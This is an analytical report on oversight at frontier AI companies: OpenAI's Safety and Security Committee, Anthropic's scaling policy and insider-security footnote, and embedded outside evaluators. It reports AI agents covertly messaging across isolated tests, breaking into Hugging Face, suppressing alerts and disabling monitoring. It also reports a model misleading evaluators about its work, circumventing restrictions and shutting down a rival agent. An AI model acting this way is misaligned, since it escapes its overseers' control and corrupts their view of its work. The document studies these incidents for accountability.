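Neither argument shows how many spies vetting deters. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with different levels of vetting and count the spies in each, including undetected ones. Long, intrusive investigations also deter honest applicants.

### What a private company can copy

An AI company can copy the more useful practices of the clearance system without government help. It can write down what counts against a person and what excuses it, so that an engineer with medical debts doesn't depend on one manager's sympathy. It can apply the same standard after hiring as before. It can also limit even trusted staff to the files their work requires, as the need-to-know rule does.

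Continuous vetting is harder to copy. Commercial services alert employers to new arrests, but they cover fewer records than the government does and must comply with consumer-reporting laws. California bars most employers from using credit reports, with exceptions that include jobs with access to trade secrets. A 1988 federal law keeps most private employers from using lie detectors, though Congress exempted government agencies, as Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) notes.

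A company also can't search intelligence files, so it can confirm that an applicant worked for a firm in Shanghai, but not whether the applicant's former manager there reports to an intelligence service.

The lighter penalty for lying to an employer matters most with someone like Shriver. Prosecutors first charged him with making false statements, mostly based on his CIA application, and he went to prison for four years after pleading guilty to conspiracy. If he had told the same lies to an AI company, it could have turned him down. But unless it also went to the FBI, he could have applied the next day to a competitor that had no way of knowing about the lies.

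## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is the main internal check on OpenAI's leaders taking too much risk, a problem that vetting staff does not address. The committee is a group of directors who can stop the release of a model even if it has passed the company's own tests. Its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. In July, after weeks of warning signs, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company during a test. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about those signs.

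### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, a few weeks after the company broke up its AI safety team (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Its first members were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to produce its first set. Altman would therefore help write advice on how his own company handled safety and then, as a director, help decide whether to accept it.

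In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, alongside the former NSA director Paul Nakasone. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) calls this an independent oversight committee. According to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), its powers grew from giving advice to delaying launches.

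The committee was "independent" mainly in the sense that no member worked for OpenAI. All four were still OpenAI directors, as is normal for a board committee, and they learned about new models from management's briefings. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

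OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later wanted a structure more like an ordinary company's. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to the plan, and in October 2025 they let a revised version go ahead in return for commitments.

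OpenAI now has two main bodies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter). The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, while OpenAI Group builds and sells the models.

Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can insist on "mitigation measures" and can go as far as stopping a release, even when a model's measured risk is low enough for OpenAI's own rules to allow it. A model that passes every test in OpenAI's framework therefore still needs the committee's acceptance. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are almost identical.

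Several other promises support this power:

- The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
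- Within a year, at least one other director must sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that criticised the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that the rule on ignoring profits covers all of the members' committee work. A member who also sits on the company's board can't lawfully oppose a delay on the grounds that it would cost money.

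OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right. It also has not explained what it counts as "safety and security", an omission that Not For Private Gain (2026) criticized in September. The committee might have a say over when a training run starts or whether OpenAI takes a military contract, or it might only review finished models.

The Foundation's board granted the committee its powers in a written resolution in September 2024. OpenAI has promised that the committee's power to halt releases will continue, but it only has to notify California before making a material change to the committee's authority. Most of the people who would vote on such a change are also directors of the company.

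Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

### Who decides before the committee does

The committee normally comes last in a chain set out in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

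| Who | What reaches them | What they can do | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Test results and reports on planned safeguards | Judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommend what to do | The chief executive |
| Chief executive, or someone he designates | The group's recommendation | Accept or reject it, and approve a release | The committee |
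| Safety and Security Committee | Management's briefings, and further reports on request | Require safeguards, or delay or halt a release | Nobody in management; the Foundation's board sets its powers |
| Foundation's board | The committee's reports | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Nobody inside OpenAI, though the attorneys general can go to court |

If testers find that a new model can write working attack software but falls just short of "High", the advisory group could recommend release with no extra safeguards, and Altman could agree. The committee could still block the release. If the group instead recommends waiting and Altman overrules it, the committee can reverse his decision, but only if it hears about the disagreement in time. Management also appoints the advisory group, so members who object too often have reason to worry about losing their position.

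The framework is out of date. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, so it doesn't describe the two-body structure or the committee's power to stop a model that is below the thresholds. It also left the safeguards for "Critical" models to a later version. By September 2026, OpenAI had decided that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical cyber capabilities, and was still working out those safeguards.

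In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, and mostly covers models released to outsiders. OpenAI could therefore bypass its advisory group without violating the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

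### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI had earlier run a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board was supposed to review major models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

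Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified about the joint board in May 2026. She said the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Piedmont Exedra reported that Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in his case against Altman and OpenAI, so she was not a neutral party. Her point is still a good one, because people who get used to skipping low-stakes reviews will find it easier to skip important ones.

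Microsoft never asked the joint board to approve the India test, so the board had no chance to use its veto. OpenAI's present committee has the same weakness, since it can't refuse a model that nobody brings to it.

Helen Toner, a member of the board that briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, said in a 2024 podcast that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. In 2026, the jury watched video depositions in which Toner and another former director again raised concerns about the company's safety processes, Courthouse News reported.

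### The delays that are public

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had asked for more data before a final review many other times, and that the wait had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

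Kolter's sworn testimony is a partial answer to Weissman, because a committee that merely approved whatever management wanted would have had no delays to report. But the names of the two models, the length of the delays and the committee's reasons are not public. There is also no public evidence that the committee has permanently stopped a release or forced a particular change to a model.

The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for short delays that do the company little harm. A six-month delay that let a competitor take customers would test the committee's power much more than a week's delay for another evaluation.

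The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If managers expect Kolter to ask for missing data, they have a reason to collect it before they meet with him, and some weak cases for release may never reach the committee. The public would see almost no evidence of this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face resulted from a series of tests and decisions over more than two months. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence, mostly from OpenAI's reports.

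| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin leaving each other messages on an improvised board |
| Later in May | A team notices the messages but does not grasp their significance |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs |
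| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and more than half of the agents joined the attack. They took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' written reasoning was not running on these tests.

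The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more money to intervene quickly when a model misbehaves. In August, OpenAI also paused many training and testing jobs involving Astra until they met stricter security rules, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee ordered the pause, so the pause can't count as evidence for or against the committee.

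The committee's best-known power was of little use here because the agents did the damage before anyone proposed releasing the newest of the models involved. But the committee's responsibilities also cover development, and "mitigation measures" is broad enough to include rules for testing. The committee could probably have required live monitoring during every cyberattack test, or required staff to report every escape to it within a day.

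The committee could not have caught the attack itself, because its members are part-time directors and the attack lasted about two and a half days. The decisions on 27 June and 7 July are a fairer test, because in each case people at OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong and carried on. If the committee heard about the first case and said nothing, it failed at its job. If it did not hear, either management failed to tell it or the staff involved did not think the problem serious enough to escalate. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

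### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it watched them.

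The state blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but refuses to give details of every incident.

That number is hard to interpret without details. Both an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have visited and the attack on Hugging Face might count as a loss of control. The state also cites newer problems. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

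According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what went wrong and would keep working with Bonta's office. The company has published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. Two days after the suit, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company uses sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring from training to release.

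Pusateri is right that Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside systems during tests. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's case was worse because its agents found previously unknown flaws in their own test environment, while the other companies' models got out because of a contractor's mistake. His reply also doesn't address the allegation about culture, which concerns what staff did after they saw the warning signs. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

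The state has sued both the company and the Foundation under unfair competition and public nuisance law, not for breach of the memorandum. Thirteen months earlier, Bonta had accepted the Foundation's committee as one of the main safeguards in the restructuring.

The penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the judge counted every misled customer. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably have more effect than either penalty, and could give the committee rules to enforce.

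### What staff tell the committee

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, from Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because he would have seen how the accounts of each model's risks were written, and a committee that relies on such accounts depends on people like him.

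The same month, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote directly to the committee and the advisory group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They deny leaking to the press and say their dealings with outside safety groups followed the rules at the time, which OpenAI was still developing. Their letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss.

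Even if it did, the effect on other staff could be the same. An engineer who saw agents passing messages between test environments might now decide not to tell a director. More encouragingly, Balesni says in the letter that he had been discussing his work with board members before he lost his job, so at least some information was reaching directors without passing through the chief executive.

### Duty to the mission and interest in growth

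Supporters can point to the committee's unusually strong written powers. Members of an ordinary board committee owe their duty to a company with shareholders and could face complaints if they gave up profits without a good business reason, whereas OpenAI's committee members must put the mission first. They can also halt a release, a power that the White House accord does not give to the board committees it calls for.

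Paul Christiano, who is openly worried about AI, also joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has a vote on its board but is only an observer on the company's. This arrangement appears to meet the promise of a second Foundation-only director about seven weeks before the deadline.

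In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A sentence about that risk in Bonta's complaint has the same wording as one of Christiano's, but the complaint attributes it to current and former employees. OpenAI probably would not have chosen Christiano if it had wanted a docile committee.

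He is still one of the few Foundation directors without a seat on the company's board. By September the Foundation had ten other directors, and all of them except Kolter sat on both boards. If the committee's members from 2024 are still serving, three of its five members also sit on both. Those three must ignore profits when they vote on safety, but that may be hard if they discussed a sales forecast in another meeting the same morning.

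Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that six of the ten have commercial links to the company or its market. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Taylor's company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial firms that buy from OpenAI. A customer might want safer models, but a long delay would also affect it.

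The Foundation itself benefits financially from OpenAI's growth. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, and OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If halting a release cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. Directors who care only about the mission could honestly see that as harming it, since the money was meant for curing diseases and preparing society for AI. The rule against considering shareholders' profits doesn't clearly exclude this argument, because the shareholder here is the charity.

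The committee's bigger weakness is probably its access to information. Kolter receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive, which helps only if management has told them. There is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help him check it. At the 2026 trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If the Foundation's chairman sees it that way, the committee may struggle to get its own staff. OpenAI has now agreed to admit outside assessors, who could give the committee a second source of information if they report to it directly.

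The memorandum lets the Foundation's board make the final decision on which resources it reasonably needs from the company, so the committee could hire staff without management's permission. A few engineers working only for the committee could read incident logs, attend cybersecurity tests and call Kolter when an agent escaped. They would cost OpenAI very little, and they might have noticed the message board in May.

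## Anthropic: who decides on risk and which insiders its security covers

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and an outside trust see the reasoning, and in one special case they must approve it too. These arrangements come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that Anthropic has revised many times since 2023. Earlier versions promised to protect model weights from theft by almost any of Anthropic's own staff. The company made that promise much narrower in May 2025, eight days before first putting it into effect.

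### How a decision gets made

The policy reached version 3.3 in May 2026, according to Anthropic's record of its changes. It relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each one describes what Anthropic's models could do, what protections are in place and why the company thinks it can carry on. The process has three steps:

1. Staff write the report, and reviewers comment on it.
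2. The Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei consider the comments and approve a final version. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took on the officer's role in 2024.
3. The company shares the report and the comments with the board and the trust.

The special case concerns "marginal" risk, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. An argument about marginal risk compares a model with what is already available. For example, Anthropic might concede that a new model could help someone make a weapon, but go ahead because a competitor's model already gives the same help. If the company relies partly on such an argument, the board and the trust must approve the report. This is sensible because every developer could use the others as its excuse. But managers are responsible for the report, so they have a lot of influence over whether its argument counts as marginal.

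Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop if the company could not show the risks were under control, whatever competitors did. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. He thinks the parts most likely to matter are the regular reports and the points at which executives, the board or the trust could veto a big advance.

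California's SB 53 penalises large developers that break their published frameworks, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its main policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's work on legislation, says the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz reprints the criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with Amodei's reply, which lists costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. If Calvin is right and the state treats the compliance framework as the binding one, only Anthropic can enforce much of the process described above.

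### The trust and the board's committee

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five members, none of whom may own shares in Anthropic. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Other members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

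The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Since April 2026, the policy has also entitled the trust to regular briefings and let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. They kept that share when the company went public in November. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four members named above is known mainly for work on AI.

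If Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a model that the company's own testers considered unsafe, without relying on a marginal argument, the trust might hear about it at a briefing and ask for an outside review. If it lost confidence in the directors it had appointed, it could replace them, and the new majority could overrule or dismiss Amodei. This would take weeks, while the company can release a model in an afternoon. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release itself. The trust's power is better suited to slower problems, such as a board that has stopped asking difficult questions.

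Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither works for Anthropic, so the committee looks like the kind of independent body that the White House accord calls for. It is unclear whether Anthropic created it for that purpose. If Anthropic intends the committee to satisfy the accord, it should have little trouble holding a meeting by the January target.

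The committee's powers are less clear than those of OpenAI's committee. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, looked for a rule on who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug companies are used to outsiders deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. But he has another company to run, and a committee of two with no AI researcher will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff choose to explain.

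### Reporting a breach

Under the 2024 version of the policy, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about a possible breach, and complaints about the officer's own conduct went to members of the board. In February 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy. The informal route is useful because an engineer who isn't sure may be willing to ask a question long before making an accusation.

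Anthropic has published little about what staff have reported. An internal review in October 2024 found a few lapses, including a round of tests completed three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. After the late tests, the company extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests would be worse. That may well be true, but the change also shows how a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule. Critics accused Anthropic of doing that seven months later.

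### The May 2025 change

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to prevent theft of the weights of more dangerous models, such as those that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or nuclear weapons.

Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. Version 2.2 then amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones. The term "sophisticated" is misleading, because the policy applied it to anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, regardless of their skill at spying.

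| Who tries to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | After 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to systems that process weights, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| An engineer who has such access, or can request it, and wants money | Covered | Not covered |
| An employee working for a foreign state, without great skill | Covered | Not covered |
| A highly sophisticated employee working for a foreign state | Not covered | Not covered |

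The standard therefore no longer covered the people with the best opportunity to steal a model. Anthropic called the change a minor revision and argued that theft mattered little to the two dangers the standard was meant to address. One was that amateurs would use a model to make weapons, and amateurs are unlikely to have an accomplice inside an AI company. The other was that a model could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, which might be dangerous even if nobody stole it.

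Critics replied that other people have good reasons to steal a valuable model, and that a stolen model could spread until it reached the amateurs. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model that can do AI research to speed up its own work. The objection that seems hardest to answer is that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised to stop organised criminals, which it would struggle to do if an ordinary engineer's account was enough to take the weights.

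The amendment's timing made the critics more suspicious. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. The policy required the ASL-3 protections to be ready as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed them. Without the amendment, Anthropic would have broken its own policy if its security met the amended standard but not the previous one.

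Outsiders can't tell whether that happened. Anthropic may have met the old standard for a while through measures too costly to keep up. Anthropic also said it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. That explains why it switched on the protections in May, but not why it had narrowed them the week before.

In the same week, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had defined which capabilities would require ASL-4, though it had not published the detailed warning signs it first promised. "Quietly" is a little unfair for the change about insiders, since Anthropic's public list of changes describes the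 new footnote plainly.

### Staff at cloud companies

The exclusion also affected people outside Anthropic. The company rents most of its computing, and its models run in other firms' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a model's weights are only as safe as the company that hosts them. According to the essay, Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams included teams at the cloud companies themselves, whose executives could order staff to open the machines.

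Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the May 2025 amendment dealt with the concern. On that reading, a cloud company's executives were sophisticated insiders, so the standard did not cover them. But another part of the policy treated data centre operators as outside suppliers. A colleague at Anthropic thought instead that the standard covered staff at partner companies who could touch the machines but had no permission to use the weights.

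The question has become more important as Anthropic has grown. Anissa Gardizy of The Wall Street Journal, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported from the draft share prospectus that the company plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion to rent chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Employees of other companies look after every building where Anthropic's models run.

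### What the policy covers now

Version 3.0 again requires Anthropic's security to protect against insider threats, according to Mowshowitz. The company also recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders as senior as the chief executive, with security at about RAND's SL4. Anthropic lists no changes concerning insiders in the three later versions.

Anthropic's security policy covers more insiders than it did in 2025, but the commitment is weaker. The company has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and it has not committed to the latter if competitors don't follow. From August 2025, the EU code, which Anthropic signed, required signatories to plan for insider threats. For about six months, Anthropic's own policy therefore committed it to less protection against its engineers than the code did.

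### What Anthropic has published about access

The most detailed account is still a list of plans from October 2024, which Anthropic described as non-binding. Several of them match RAND's advice:

- Research tools would work without direct access to the weights.
- Nobody would keep powerful access to the weights permanently. An employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would then expire.
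- Staff would have different clearance levels, which would also restrict who could see training techniques and hyperparameters.
- Decoys, including fake model weights, would reveal anyone looking for things to steal.
- Security staff would regularly sweep the offices for hidden recording devices.

By April 2025 Anthropic had set up an executive council to oversee security and built an in-house security team, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. In May it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights.

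The list contains almost nothing about staff. In it, Anthropic promises a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks, but does not mention background checks. The one reference to "vetting" concerns outside customers who want looser safeguards. Under the EU code, Anthropic should be running background checks on staff or have justified a substitute. But it does not appear to have published what any checks cover, whether it repeats them or how it treats contractors.

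Anthropic also does not seem to have published how many people can reach the weights. It had about 5,300 staff in September 2026. If 1% of them could request access, that would be 53 people, close to RAND's cap of 50 for those who work with weights directly, and the 2025 footnote would have been a modest change. If 20% could, that would be 1,060 people, and the change would have been very large. The company could settle this by publishing a rough number, which would be of little use to a thief.

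### METR's review of the Risk Report

METR is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's latest Risk Report. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of misalignment leading to catastrophic harm was low.

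That was one level higher than the "very low" rating in February. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes some of the behaviour behind the new rating. In tests designed to provoke such behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, got around restrictions and shut down a competing AI agent. Anthropic thought the evidence might still have justified "very low".

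A company can argue that such a risk is low because the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, because training has made it unwilling to, or because people could catch it in time. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and put much less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

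An argument that relies on models' limited ability gets weaker as the models improve. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a separate investigation in which METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's review of the Risk Report came out 14 weeks after the period the report covered. At double speed, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in those weeks as it previously made in half a year.

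The same investigation raised the question of who decides that a model has crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Under the policy, the company's executives make the official judgement, though outsiders can say publicly that a threshold has been crossed. One threshold is AI that doubles the overall pace of AI progress compared with its pace from 2018 to 2024. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' findings, this threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

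### Evaluators inside the building

On 15 October, five days before METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Evaluators who work in the office can make up for a board committee's dependence on managers' briefings. They can read the original logs, question the engineer who wrote them and notice when a report leaves something out. Someone looking for such things might have understood the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

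Evaluators cannot stop a release, so they need to report to someone who can. The White House accord calls for outside auditors to report to the board's committee. That would be especially useful when a company redacts findings before publication, provided the directors see the full version. In METR's study of the speed of research, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress, along with other findings that had shaped METR's view of the risk.

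Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four groups of "embedded assessors". The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
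| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Four agreed claims about whether models work against OpenAI and whether it would notice |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can remove customer data, legal advice, details of model architecture and similar material | No veto on conclusions; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
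| Facts learned in conversation | No special rule announced | Apollo must confirm them independently or get OpenAI to attest to them |

The terms for Apollo come from its own announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Of the other three assessors, METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is examining the inner workings of models during training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

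Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter a worried engineer from getting in touch. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised, and the terms support his view.

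Anthropic gives METR more access than its other evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier so far.

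### The objection that companies choose their own examiners

One objection is that the company chooses the evaluators, writes the terms and sometimes pays them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. An evaluator whose best work depends on access has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it is unpaid.

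Anthropic bars its evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or for their operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing a host more easily than a small consultancy could. METR also called the Risk Report far from adequate within a week of the announcement about its desks and laptops, which is better evidence of independence than any rule about shares.

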